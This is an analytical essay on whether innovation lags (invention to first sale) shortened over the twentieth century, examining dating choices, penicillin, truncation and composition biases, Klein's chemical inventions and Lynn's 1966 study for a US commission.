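# Whether the time from invention to commercial introduction shortened over the twentieth century

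## What an innovation lag is and how it is dated

An innovation lag is the number of years between an invention and its commercial introduction. "Invention" means the first working demonstration, or the first full technical description, of a new product or process. "Commercial introduction" means its first sale or regular commercial use. For example, *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) dates the invention of nylon by W. H. Carothers to 1928 and its introduction by Du Pont to 1939, a lag of eleven years.

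Since the 1960s a number of studies have reported that innovation lags shortened over the twentieth century, and some writers have extrapolated the trend towards zero. Whether lags shortened affects how well past cases predict the time a new technology will take to reach buyers. Nylon's lag of eleven years and the zipper's of 27 are fair evidence about new materials and fasteners if lags have stayed roughly constant. If lags have shrunk, estimates based on past cases will be too long, especially those based on the oldest cases.

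The record has three competing interpretations. One is that lags shrank. Another is that the apparent fall comes from how researchers drew their samples, for instance from lists compiled too soon to include the slow inventions of the preceding few decades. Some researchers also think that certain lags grew longer, because innovators have more to learn as knowledge accumulates.

### The stages, and which interval each study measures

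The economist Joseph Schumpeter divided technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion, which *The structure of invention* (2007) explains as the creation of new technologies, their commercial introduction and their spread. Work on lags needs a finer division. Discovery comes first, when somebody notices an effect, such as a mould that kills bacteria. Invention follows, when somebody turns the effect into something that works, or fully describes how to do so. A firm then pays for development and, if it succeeds, makes a first sale. Later, competitors enter the market, and the product spreads among users and from country to country. Improvement continues throughout. Enos calls the period from invention to the first commercial plant the "alpha phase" and the later improvement of the process the "beta phase", which he thinks may matter just as much.

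Economists usually use "innovation" to mean commercial introduction, but not all of them do. Hall (2003) reserves the word for the first "public" use of a new product, process or practice, and notes that some of the literature applies it to adoption, on the view that every adopter reworks an invention for its own purposes. So a lag "from invention to innovation" might end with the first sale anywhere, or when a particular factory installed the new machine.

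The studies that bear on the trend measure between different stages. Lynn, whose twenty innovations informed a US government commission in 1966, separated an incubation period, from basic discovery to the start of commercial development, from a commercial development period, from the commitment of development funds to commercial introduction. *From Invention to Commercialization* (Klein, 1977) reports a Battelle study that timed nine developments from "initial conception" to "first realization". *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measures from commercial introduction to when later competitors start to enter. In 2015 the UK Energy Research Centre reviewed 14 innovations and, according to a column in Business Standard (2017), counted from invention to widespread commercialisation. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates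 adoption lags, the years from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country.

| Case | Start of interval | End of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Enos | Invention | First commercial application or sale |
| Lynn, incubation period | Basic discovery | Start of commercial development |
| Lynn, commercial development period | Commitment of development funds | Commercial introduction |
| Battelle study, in Klein | Initial conception | First realization |
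| Agarwal and Gort | First firm's commercial introduction | Start of entry by later competitors |
| UK Energy Research Centre, in Business Standard | Invention | Widespread commercialisation |
| *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* | Invention | First use in a given country |
| Studies that trace science into technology | Scientific paper | Technology that draws on it |
| AI methods | First demonstration or full description | First product |

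Averages from different rows are not comparable. Enos finds a mean of 13.6 years for 35 products, while *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* reports an average adoption lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. These figures don't conflict, because the 42-year average includes late adopters as well as early ones. Likewise, a fall in one interval is weak evidence of a fall in another. For example, competitors could arrive much sooner after a first sale even if the time from invention to first sale did not shorten.

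### Why both dates involve choice

The starting date of a lag depends on what counts as an invention. BBVA OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, an economist's essay on science and industry, cites the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's warning that a bare scientific idea is not yet an invention, because a period of intense design work lies between the idea and the product. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* applies a stricter test, that an invention must be practical. It therefore classes early light bulbs, which burned out too quickly, and early computing machines, which were too slow, as interesting prototypes. A researcher who applied this test would get short lags almost by definition, since a practical device that people will pay for is already close to being a product.

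Enos uses a looser test, "the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form", and admits that his choice of originating inventions is "quite arbitrary". His own field, the cracking of heavy oil into petrol, shows how much the lag depends on that choice. In 1889 two chemists, Dewar and Redwood, patented a method of cracking oil under pressure. Around 1910 William Burton, a refinery manager at Standard Oil of Indiana, and his assistant specified which fraction of the crude to crack and designed the apparatus. The company put the process to work in 1913. The lag is therefore 24 years or three, and Enos lists both. The lag for fluid catalytic cracking, which refiners first installed in 1942, also depends on the starting point. W. W. Odell applied for a patent on the fluidised bed in 1929, but the application to extend it to cracking dates from 1936, and most of the development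 work began in 1938, so the lag could be 13, six or four years.

Such differences may not average out over a long list. Five products appear both in Enos's list and in a table of "incubation intervals" in *How Is Science Done?*, a textbook. The two sources differ by only one to three years for nylon (11 years in Enos, 12 in the textbook), xerography (13 and 15) and the zipper (27 and 30). For radar, Enos gives 13 years, counting from 1922, while the textbook gives 32, counting from 1907. For the self-winding watch, Enos gives 6 years and the textbook 16, because the textbook's end date is 11 years later. The five lags average 14 years in Enos and 21 in the textbook.

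A single item can also change an average substantially. The longest lag in Enos's list, 79 years, is for the fluorescent lamp, because he counts from Becquerel's work in 1859. Without the lamp, his mean drops from 13.6 years to 11.6. The median of all 35 lags is eight years. Enos chose these products because their dates were easy to find, and he warns that mixing industries and periods in one class may itself produce bias.

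End dates are often uncertain because nobody recorded the first sale. Klein notes that for some innovations the year of commercial success is an estimate from "the general flow of events", and commercial success is later and vaguer than a first sale. He adds that the country that introduces an invention isn't always the one it came from, so a compiler has to decide whose market counts. Inventions with many uses are also hard to date. *Radical Innovations* reports that Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first declined to seek a patent on the laser because they saw no relevance to telephones; by 1988 a transatlantic fibre-optic cable was in service. A compiler could end the laser's lag at the first sale of any laser or at the use that mattered most.

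These dating choices would not distort a trend if compilers made them consistently. Starting every case ten years too early, for example, adds ten years to old and new lags alike. But if a compiler dates old products from a physicist's observation and recent ones from a patent or a company project, the measured lags will shrink even if the actual time from invention to commercial introduction did not.

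### Penicillin

Penicillin is a good test because its history is well documented. On 3 September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mould had cleared the bacteria around it on a culture dish. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, his June 1929 paper mentioned possible use in treatment only in passing, and his assistants could not isolate the unstable substance. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, records that Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, successfully treated eye infections in newborn babies with penicillin in 1930. But Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, finds no progress for a decade towards isolating penicillin as a drug.

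Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem at Oxford in 1939. Their group infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the treated ones alive. Gaynes dates the experiment to May 1939, but the American Chemical Society dates Florey's mouse tests to 1940, so August 1940, when *The Lancet* published the group's paper, is the safer date. In February 1941 an Oxford policeman became the group's first patient. He improved within days, then died after the supply ran out.

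There are just as many candidates for the end. Gaynes reports that by September 1943 the stock was large enough to meet the needs of the Allied forces. Pfizer opened the first commercial plant for large-scale production by deep fermentation on 1 March 1944. American pharmacies could sell the drug from 15 March 1945, a Dutch firm began marketing its own version in January 1946, and general sale in Britain, where the story began, started on 1 June 1946. Subtracting calendar years, as Enos does, gives these lags:

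| Start | Allied forces supplied, 1943 | US pharmacies, 1945 | General sale in Britain, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming's observation, 1928 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| Fleming's paper, 1929 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Oxford group's paper, 1940 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Oxford group's first patient, 1941 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

So the lag can be anywhere from two to 18 years. *How Is Science Done?* gives a longer lag of 30 years for "antibiotics", from 1910 to 1940. The starting point may be Salvarsan, the syphilis drug that Paul Ehrlich introduced in 1910. The end point is the year of the Oxford paper, which is a starting point in the table above.

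Writers have used penicillin to illustrate both fast and slow innovation, and each description is right for the interval chosen. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics* calls the short time from the recognition of the drug's value to its mass availability one of its true wonders. The Roots of Progress counts more than a decade from Fleming's discovery to the drug developed at Oxford, and calls that normal.

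A fixed definition helps to date the lag but doesn't remove all doubt. Fleming's observation counts as a discovery rather than an invention. The Oxford paper described how to produce and purify penicillin and showed that it worked in animals, which is close to a full technical description of the drug. Counting from that paper to the first sale in American pharmacies in 1945 gives a lag of five years. But Paine's patients got better in 1930, and if that counts as a working demonstration, as one could fairly argue, the lag is 15 years. The date of first sale is uncertain too. Penicillin already had a price of twenty dollars per 100,000 units in 1943, so it was being sold well before it reached pharmacies. Even the pharmacy date was a little uncertain at the time, as Time magazine warned that sales might start late because the regulator had to approve individual products.

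The Second World War makes it hard to draw lessons from penicillin's innovation lag. The US government examined more than 175 companies, chose 21 to make the drug and gave them priority for building materials. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944. The government's support surely shortened the wait for large-scale supply. But military priority also kept penicillin from most civilians in the meantime, so a lag measured to the date of general sale includes a delay unrelated to the technology.

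### Two ways of grouping the cases

To find a trend, a researcher has to group the items by period into cohorts, using either the date of invention or the date of introduction. Enos's list includes a mechanical cotton picker that an inventor conceived in 1889 and International Harvester introduced in 1942. Grouping by invention date puts its 53-year lag in the 1880s with the wireless telegraph's eight-year lag, while grouping by introduction date puts it in the 1940s with the three-year lags of DDT and the long-playing record.

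Grouping products by year of commercial introduction can mean different things in different studies. Agarwal and Gort, who group products this way, measure the interval from introduction to the entry of competitors, so their groups reflect when the interval starts. Enos's intervals end at introduction, so grouping his products by that year would sort them by when the interval ends.

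## How a sample can show shrinking lags when nothing has sped up

Grouping products by invention date can produce a steep fall in lags even if the true lag never changed. Suppose that in 1970 a researcher lists products already on sale, finds the year each was invented and averages the lags by invention date. An invention from 1910 has had 60 years to reach the market, so it will be on the list unless it was extremely slow. An invention from 1960 will be there only if it took ten years or less. Leaving out the slower inventions, which statisticians call right truncation, lowers the average lag for 1960.

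### How large the false fall can be

The effect is easy to calculate if lags follow an exponential distribution, which means that an unsold invention has the same chance of reaching the market every year, however long it has already waited. Let the true mean lag be m years for every invention in every period, and take the inventions made a years before the sample date. A fraction e^(−a/m) of them remain unsold. Since past waiting makes no difference, the unsold ones will wait another m years on average, which gives them a mean lag of a + m. The overall mean is the weighted average of the sold and the unsold:

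m = (1 − e^(−a/m)) × (mean lag of the sold) + e^(−a/m) × (a + m)

Rearranging gives the average that the researcher will find:

mean lag of the sold = m − a/(e^(a/m) − 1)

If the true mean is 20 years, the list from 1970 looks like this:

| Year of invention | Age in 1970 (a) | Share on sale by 1970 | Mean lag on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 60 | 95% | 16.9 |
| 1930 | 40 | 86% | 13.7 |
| 1950 | 20 | 63% | 8.4 |
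| 1960 | 10 | 39% | 4.6 |

The researcher would report that lags fell by almost three quarters in 50 years. For very recent inventions, the formula gives a mean lag of about half their age, whatever the true mean, so the measured lag always falls to zero by the date the list was compiled. Repeating the survey in 2000 would reveal the error, because the average lag for the inventions of 1960 would then be 13.7 years instead of 4.6.

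A list's opening date can make the false fall steeper. Suppose a list includes only products introduced between 1950 and 1980. An invention from 1920 qualifies only if it took at least 30 years, so the list omits inventions of the 1920s that reached the market quickly. With the same true mean of 20 years, the average lag on this list is 41.4 years for inventions of 1920, 11.4 for those of 1950 and 4.6 for those of 1970. Epidemiologists call this kind of omission left truncation, and *Two biases in incubation time estimation related to exposure* finds that ignoring it makes estimates of incubation times too long.

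Epidemiologists have studied truncation closely because they often have to estimate delays while an outbreak is under way. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. A patient whose symptoms began on 20 March would be in that sample only if they died within about 16 days, while a patient who fell ill on 31 March would have to have died within five. The later patients would seem to die faster even if the disease had not changed. In a sample of 304 British deaths, the mean time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days. One family of models that allowed for truncation estimated the true mean at between 19 and 36 days.

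The distortion is worst when an analyst is looking for a trend. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points out that truncation hardly affects cases from early in an outbreak but can remove many recent ones. An analyst who uses time as the explanatory variable therefore compares nearly complete early data with badly incomplete recent data.

Large data sets can also show false trends. A 2023 paper in *Nature* used millions of observations and reported that patents had become less disruptive over the decades. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) attributes 88% of that decline to truncated citation data. The dispute is about citations rather than lags, but it involves a similar mistake.

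### Grouping by introduction date

Sorting products by year of introduction avoids right truncation. Everything firms introduced in the 1950s was on sale by 1970, whether its inventor had the idea in 1949 or 1890. But this grouping has its own bias, which depends on how fast the number of inventions is growing.

Consider the products introduced in 1960. Those with a lag of five years come from the inventions of 1955, and those with a lag of 40 years come from the inventions of 1920. If there were far fewer inventions in 1920 than in 1955, long lags will be scarce among the introductions of 1960 for that reason alone. When the number of inventions grows at a rate g, the pool that could supply a lag of t years is smaller by a factor of e^(−gt). Multiplying the exponential distribution by that factor gives another exponential distribution, with a shorter mean:

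mean lag among introductions = m/(1 + gm)

If the true mean lag is 20 years and the number of inventions per year stays constant, the lags among introductions also average 20 years. If the number grows by 3% a year, they average 12.5 years, and if it shrinks by 1% a year, they average 25.

Steady growth in the number of inventions makes every period's lags look too short by the same proportion, so it creates no trend, but a change in the growth rate does. If growth rises from zero to 3% a year and stays there, a researcher would see lags shorten gradually for half a century. The mean lag among introductions would fall from 20 years to 16.8 after two decades and 13.9 after four, approaching 12.5.

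It is hard to establish whether this happened in the twentieth century. In *Invention*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton reports that US residents received between about 30,000 and 50,000 US patents a year from 1910 to 1990, and about 80,000 a year by the start of the twenty-first century. If the number of inventions followed the number of patents, the growth bias would have been small for most of the century and larger near its end. But Edgerton distrusts patent counts and thinks no measure is good enough to establish whether the rate of invention rose or fell.

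Grouping inventions by introduction date can also make lags seem to lengthen when they haven't. Suppose a compiler accepts only inventions made after 1900. A product introduced in 1910 can have a lag of at most ten years, while one introduced in 1960 can have a lag of up to 60. If the true mean lag stays at 20 years and the number of inventions per year doesn't grow, the average lag is 4.6 years for products introduced in 1910 and 16.9 years for those introduced in 1960. These are the figures from the truncation table in reverse order.

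In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) call grouping by the first event "forward" and grouping by the second event "backward". In most settings they recommend forward grouping with a correction for right truncation. They also warn against correcting for truncation and growth at the same time, because doing both can make delays look too long.

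### Klein's twenty chemical inventions

Klein's table of twenty chemical inventions shows how much the grouping matters. Klein, director of licensing at the chemical company Monsanto, combined an earlier compilation with published case histories. He measures each lag to the year of commercial success, which he defines as the point where annual profits cover annual expenses.

| Product | Invention | Commercial success | Lag in years |
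|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening of liquid fats | 1902 | 1909 | 7 |
| Silicones | 1904 | 1943 | 39 |
| Bakelite | 1909 | 1913 | 4 |
| Cellophane | 1912 | 1924 | 12 |
| Synthetic detergents | 1913 | 1930 | 17 |
| Insulin | 1920 | 1925 | 5 |
| Tetraethyl lead | 1921 | 1930 | 9 |
| Kodachrome film | 1923 | 1935 | 12 |
| Neoprene | 1925 | 1932 | 7 |
| Catalytic cracking | 1925–30 | 1941 | 11 or more |
| Nylon | 1928 | 1939 | 11 |
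| Penicillin | 1928 | 1944 | 16 |
| Crease-resistant fabric | 1929 | 1932 | 3 |
| Methyl methacrylate polymers | 1930 | 1936 | 6 |
| Polyethylene | 1933 | 1944 | 11 |
| DDT | 1939 | 1942 | 3 |
| Streptomycin | 1939 | 1944 | 5 |
| Teflon | 1939 | 1945 | 6 |
| Polyester fibre | 1941 | 1953 | 12 |
| Orlon fibre | 1942 | 1948 | 6 |

Klein writes that fewer than half of the twenty took less than ten years, but by his own table eleven did. Counting catalytic cracking as 11 years, the overall mean is 10.1. The trend depends on which column sorts the rows:

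| Grouping | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Invention before 1925, or from 1925 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| Commercial success before 1936, or from 1936 | 8.4 | 11.5 |

The mean lag for the same twenty products falls by five years when they are grouped by invention date and rises by three when they are grouped by date of success. Silicones account for much of the reversal. Like the cotton picker's lag in Enos's list, their 39-year lag is in the earlier group by invention date and in the later group by date of success. Without silicones, the mean goes from 9.4 to 8.1 years by invention date and from 8.4 to 8.7 by date of success. Silicones are not the whole explanation, because the median for the full list also falls by invention date, from 10.5 to 6.5 years, and rises by date of success, from 7 to 11.

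Both groupings are biased toward the results they give. If DDT, streptomycin or Teflon had taken as long as silicones did, it would have succeeded in 1978, too late for Klein's 1977 paper. Klein also included only twentieth-century inventions, so a product that succeeded in 1913 could not have had a lag of 20 years. The table is therefore poor evidence for a trend in either direction.

Klein concluded that the time needed for innovation was not shrinking. He based this partly on the Battelle study of nine developments, in which the three completed since 1960 took an average of 19 years, compared with 18 for all nine. This comparison groups the developments by when they were completed. If they are grouped by when they were first conceived, those conceived before 1937 averaged 23 years and the rest averaged 14.4. Klein may have been right, but these nine cases don't establish it.

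### Inventions that never sell

Right truncation removes the inventions that have not sold yet, and many more will never sell. Edgerton complains that historians have covered "only some of the technologies which were later successful", and he argues that the twentieth century produced so many inventions that most of them had to fail. People forgot most of these failures, and often lost them altogether. The lags of successful products are therefore a poor guide to how long an inventor should expect to wait, because most inventions never sell.

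Survivorship bias can distort a trend when the conditions for survival change. If one invention in ten succeeds in every decade, and success is unrelated to speed, the successes of different decades are comparable. But suppose that an unsold invention always has the same yearly chance of reaching the market, with a mean lag of 20 years if its owners persist. In an early period owners persist indefinitely, while in a later one they drop any project that has not sold within ten years. The average lag among products that reach the market then falls from 20 years to 4.6, although no project has moved faster and fewer succeed. The arithmetic is the same as for right truncation, with the age of abandonment in place of the age of the cohort, but waiting for more data will not remove the bias because the abandoned products never reach the market.

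Selective memory may bias a sample in a similar way. Historians may remember an old invention because of its long struggle for acceptance, while a recent one may be listed simply because it is on sale. This would make old lags look longer than they typically were, by an unknown amount.

### A changing mix of technologies

Suppose drugs always take 20 years from invention to first sale and software always takes five. An early group of eight drugs and two programs has a mean lag of 17 years, and a later group of two drugs and eight programs has a mean lag of eight years. The mean falls by more than half, even though neither type has sped up, because the later group contains more software. This is called a composition effect.

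The average lag can fall even when every type of invention takes longer to reach the market. If drugs in the later period take 22 years and software takes six, the later group's mean is 9.2 years, far below the earlier group's 17. A researcher can detect this by applying the early mix to the later lags. Eight drugs at 22 years and two programs at six give a mean of 18.8, so with the mix held constant, the average lag rose.

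How much a composition effect matters depends on the question. If software has become a larger share of all inventions, the typical new product does reach buyers sooner, which matters to an investor who backs many kinds of invention. The change is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how long a new drug will take. If software's share grew only in the sample, the fall in the average would mislead both of them.

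The lists of inventions may be unrepresentative. Edgerton argues that inventive effort in electricity, chemicals and mechanical engineering expanded during the twentieth century. The largest private spenders on research and development in 1997 were General Motors and Ford. He objects to the familiar story in which invention moves from chemicals and electricity to electronics and rockets, and then to computers and biotechnology. A compiler who follows that story will pick old cases from chemicals and recent ones from computing, and will miss recent engines and materials.

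### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a fixed window, which means counting only lags up to some limit, and only for inventions old enough to have shown a lag that long. A 20-year window suits Klein's table, since his newest invention dates from 1942 and his case histories appeared in a 1969 edition. This window excludes only silicones. Without them, the fall in lags by invention date shrinks from five years to 1.3. That is less than its standard error of about two years, so it could easily be chance.

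A window discards the long lags, where much of any real change might lie. In the exponential model, halving the true mean lag from 20 years to 10 lowers the average within a 20-year window only from 8.4 years to 6.9, and twenty products are too few to detect that change reliably. A 20-year window also excludes the newest inventions, which in 2026 means anything invented after 2006.

In the 1980s, statisticians developed a more efficient way to estimate how long people infected with HIV took to develop AIDS. Researchers knew exactly when transfusion patients had been infected, but they knew only of those who had already fallen ill. Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986) recognised in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period* that the simple average of 2.6 years was too low, because people who developed AIDS more slowly had not yet been diagnosed.

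Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, solved part of the problem by reversing the time axis. For each possible lag, their method takes the cases with a lag of that length or less and calculates what share had exactly that length. It uses only cases that started early enough for a lag that long to have been observed.

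A small example with inventions shows how this works. Suppose that half of all inventions take ten years to sell, 30% take 20 years and 20% take 30 years. A researcher has ten inventions from each of three cohorts, aged 30, 20 and ten years, but can see only those on sale:

| Age of cohort | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 20 years | Lag of 30 years | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 5 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
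| 20 years | 5 | 3 | unseen | 13.8 |
| 10 years | 5 | unseen | unseen | 10 |

The simple average of the 23 visible lags is 14.3 years. The reverse-time method starts with the longest lag. Only the oldest cohort is old enough for a 30-year lag to be visible, and two of its ten products took that long, so 80% of lags are 20 years or less. The two oldest cohorts are old enough for 20-year lags to be visible. Together they contain 16 products with lags of 20 years or less, six at 20 years and ten at ten years. Ten sixteenths of 80% is 50%, so half of all lags are ten years. The method has recovered the true shares, which are 50% at ten years, 30% at 20 years and 20% at 30 years, and the true mean of 17 years.

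Such corrections can work well on real data. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* applied a truncation correction to 65 early COVID-19 cases from Wuhan. The correction raised the estimated mean incubation period from 3.49 days to 4.69. A later set of 162 cases gave 4.84 days, close to the corrected estimate.

However, no method can recover lags longer than the oldest cohort's age. The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for right-truncated data, uses AIDS cases in which the earliest infection came only 3.5 years before the data were collected, so longer incubation periods could not appear. Analysts have to assume how common those longer periods were, and the same data can't test the assumption. Different assumptions led early AIDS researchers to very different answers. *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*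 (Medley, Anderson and Cox, 1987) estimated a mean of 8.23 years for adults, while two earlier analyses had suggested 4.5 and 15 years.

The basic reverse-time method poses a further problem for a study of trends, because it pools all the cohorts and assumes that their lags follow one distribution, which is the point in dispute. Seaman and colleagues describe extensions that let the lag depend on the date of the first event, here the invention. These would allow a proper test of whether lags changed. In effect, the test compares cohorts only over lags that could have been observed in both. If the newest cohort is ten years old, the test can show whether quick successes became quicker, but not whether slow ones did.

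Including unsold inventions would be better still. Suppose a researcher starts with 100 inventions made ten years ago, of which 39 have sold after an average of 4.6 years and 61 have not. Counting ten years for each unsold invention, the total waiting time is about 790 years. Dividing that by the 39 sales gives roughly 20 years, the true mean in the exponential model. The calculation is possible only because the researcher knows that the other 61 exist. It also assumes that they could all still sell. If most of them never will, it overestimates how long the rest will take.

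Such a list has to come from records made before anyone knew which inventions would succeed. Patents are the obvious candidate, but Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, calls them a biased sample of inventive activity and says researchers must adjust for the bias. Edgerton adds that some inventions have no patent, that few patents come into use, and that owners have kept 10% or fewer in force for the full term. A patent may lapse because the idea failed or because it was never meant for sale. A company's internal project files might be more informative, if the company kept them.

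Comparing cases within one industry reduces composition effects but leaves few cases. The fibres in Klein show no clear trend. Nylon, invented in 1928, took 11 years to reach the market, polyester (1941) took 12, Orlon (1942) took six and Monsanto's Acrilan (1943) took 19. Acrilan took about three times as long as Orlon, although both are acrylic fibres.

Klein's figures for seven Monsanto projects, including Acrilan, look more like a real fall in lags. The three projects from the 1940s average 16 years, and the four from 1950 onwards average nine. The average also falls when the projects are grouped by when they succeeded, from 14.5 years for the four that succeeded by 1965 to 8.7 for the three that succeeded in the 1970s, so right truncation can't be the whole explanation. But seven projects are very few, and two of the last three were uses of the same artificial turf.

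Regulations can change even within one industry. US pesticides registered in 1974–75 had taken an average of 97 months from discovery, including 42 months for registration. If regulators had required less in an earlier decade, a comparison between the two periods would reflect the change in regulation as well as any change in the speed of development.

### Checks for any reported trend

A claim that lags shrank is only as good as its answers to a few questions about the sample:

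- When did the compiler close the list, and could the newest inventions have shown lags as long as the oldest ones did? An AI method first described in 2020, for example, can't have a lag of more than six years by 2026.
- Does the trend keep its direction when one sorts the cases by the other date? If it reverses, as in Klein's chemical table, the sample may be too small or too selective to show a trend.
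- Does the trend depend on one case? Removing silicones lowers the average for Klein's early inventions by almost four years, and Lynn's sample of twenty innovations is no larger than that table.
- Did the compiler choose the cases before or after learning which ones succeeded?
- Do lags fall within each type of technology, or only in the average across types?
- Did the compiler date old and recent inventions by the same rule?

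## Lynn's twenty innovations and the 1966 US commission

In February 1966 the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress told the US president and Congress in *Technology and the American Economy* that the lag between discovery and commercial application had shortened. Its main evidence was Frank Lynn's study of twenty innovations. Lynn was one of several researchers the commission had asked for papers.

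Congress had created the commission in August 1964 because it was worried about jobs. Unemployment had risen from about 3% after the Korean War, and at the peak of each later business cycle it was higher than at the one before. Many people blamed technology, and some feared that machines would eventually do almost all work. The commission instead attributed the high general level of unemployment to weak demand, and thought technology mainly affected which workers lost their jobs and where.

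Congress had also asked for an assessment of the pace of technological change, past and prospective, with the next decade in mind. Lynn's part was to find out how quickly technologies developed and spread. The commission published his paper, *An Investigation of the Rate of Development and Diffusion of Technology in Our Modern Industrial Society*, in *Employment impact of technology change* (1966), an appendix to its report. The report itself has a table of his averages, in years:

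| Group | Incubation period | Commercial development period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Consumer innovations | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Industrial innovations | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Private development funds | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Federal development funds | 12 | 7 | 19 |

### Where the fall occurred

The total fell by 23 years between the first period and the last. Incubation accounts for 21 of those years and commercial development for the other two, having risen from seven years to eight before dropping to five. The commission nevertheless wrote that every step had accelerated, and in its text it gave the seven and the five but not the eight. The rise and much of the later drop may mean nothing, because in a group of seven innovations, a single project that took seven years longer would add a year to the mean.

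Development time varies little across the table. Consumer innovations took 14 years less than industrial ones in total, but their commercial development took a year longer. Development took seven years for both privately and federally funded projects. By Lynn's figures, firms were only slightly quicker at turning a funded project into a product after the Second World War than before the First. Most of the reduction came in the wait before anyone committed funds, and the length of that wait depends on when a researcher thinks it began.

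Lynn's incubation period begins with "basic discovery and establishment of technical feasibility", two events that can be decades apart. His total is close to an innovation lag if measured from feasibility, but measuring from discovery adds the time inventors needed to make anything work.

### How the stages worked in practice

*A Survey of Satellite Power Stations* (Bloomquist, 1976) reprinted several chronologies from the commission's appendix. Bloomquist, writing for the consulting company PRC, wanted to know how long a power station in orbit might take to develop. The chronologies divide each technology's history into basic research, incubation, commercial development and commercial growth.

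The table below covers four of them. Each stage starts with the first event under its heading. The last three columns also give the innovation lag, which runs from the first working demonstration to the first sale or order.

| Technology | Incubation starts | Development starts | Incubation in years | Working demonstration | First sale or order | Innovation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1905 | 1909 | 4 | 1903 | 1909 | 6 |
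| Television | 1907 | 1929 | 22 | 1927 | 1939 | 12 |
| Electronic computer | 1929 | 1946 | 17 | 1946 | 1951 | 5 |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | 1930 | 1948 | 18 | 1952 | 1955 | 3 |

The length of television's incubation depends heavily on which invention is taken as the start. PRC's chronology starts in 1907, with a patent on a device for receiving pictures from a nearby transmitter, which gives 22 years. PRC classes a mechanical scanning system of 1884 as basic research, but starting there would give 45 years. Starting from Vladimir Zworykin's 1923 patent on an electronic camera tube, arguably the ancestor of the sets people bought, would give six.

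The boundary between incubation and development also varies. Numerically controlled machine tools follow coded instructions instead of an operator's hand. PRC dates their commercial development from 1948, when the US Air Force paid the Parsons Corporation to investigate whether such tools were feasible. Feasibility is supposed to come before incubation, but here incubation had started 18 years earlier, with a patent for controlling machine tools by punched cards. MIT demonstrated the first prototype in 1952, in the middle of the commercial development period, although the first working demonstration would normally count as the invention.

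Dating the computer raises a similar problem. PRC's chronology starts commercial development with ENIAC, the first electronic computer with vacuum tubes, so the preceding 17 years of incubation were spent on earlier kinds of calculating machine. Charles Babbage's designs of the 1820s and 1830s count as basic research. Counting from them would extend the incubation period to more than a century.

PRC's chronology starts the airplane's stages late. It dates incubation from the Wright brothers' longer flights of 1905, although they had established feasibility in 1903. It dates commercial development from the US Army's order of 1909, although an order is already a sale, and commercial growth only from 1917. The dates also aren't always reliable. For example, the chronology has Charles Lindbergh crossing the Atlantic in both 1919 and 1927.

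In order of when development began, the four incubation periods are 4, 22, 17 and 18 years, so they don't fall as Lynn's averages do. If all four technologies belong to his twenty, the airplane's incubation was far shorter than the first period's mean of 30 years, and the two postwar cases took about twice their group's mean of nine. The rest of the postwar group must then have had very short incubations, averaging about three years if the group had five members. The innovation lags are shorter in the two later cases than in the two earlier ones, but four technologies chosen as illustrations can't establish a trend.

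### Twenty cases in three periods

The twenty innovations average fewer than seven per period. PRC gives overall means of 19 years for incubation and seven for development. Those means fit the period averages best if the first period has six or seven innovations, the second about nine and the last four or five, though other splits are possible because of rounding.

A single innovation can greatly change the mean of a group that small. Adding one with a 40-year incubation period to a last group of five would raise the group's mean from nine years to 14. PRC also notes that incubation varied a great deal from case to case. If it varied as much as an exponential distribution implies, the 21-year difference between the first and last periods has a standard error of about 12 years. The difference suggests that incubation became shorter, but chance could have produced a good part of it.

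The commission's report does not specify which date it used to assign innovations to periods, but it cannot have been the date of discovery. A footnote limits the sample to innovations whose commercial development started between 1885 and 1950. Anything discovered in 1945 or later could therefore have had an incubation period of at most five years, but the mean for 1945–64 is nine years.

Lynn most likely grouped the innovations by when development started. The first period opens in 1885, the year the earliest development began, and PRC describes a table that listed the start date for each of the twenty. If Lynn grouped them this way, the postwar group covers only the six years from 1945 to 1950, despite its label. Grouping by commercial introduction is also possible, because a project that began in 1950 might have reached the market a few years later.

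Under either grouping, Lynn sorted incubation periods by a date at or after their end, so the fall he found can't come from right truncation, the main suspected cause in Klein's chemical table. Growth in the number of discoveries could still have shortened the average. But in the exponential model, cutting the mean from 30 years to nine would require growth to rise from zero to almost 8% a year and stay there for decades, and there is no sign of such growth in the US patent counts. A burst of wartime research is a more plausible explanation, since projects that started in 1945–50 would then have drawn heavily on discoveries only a few years old.

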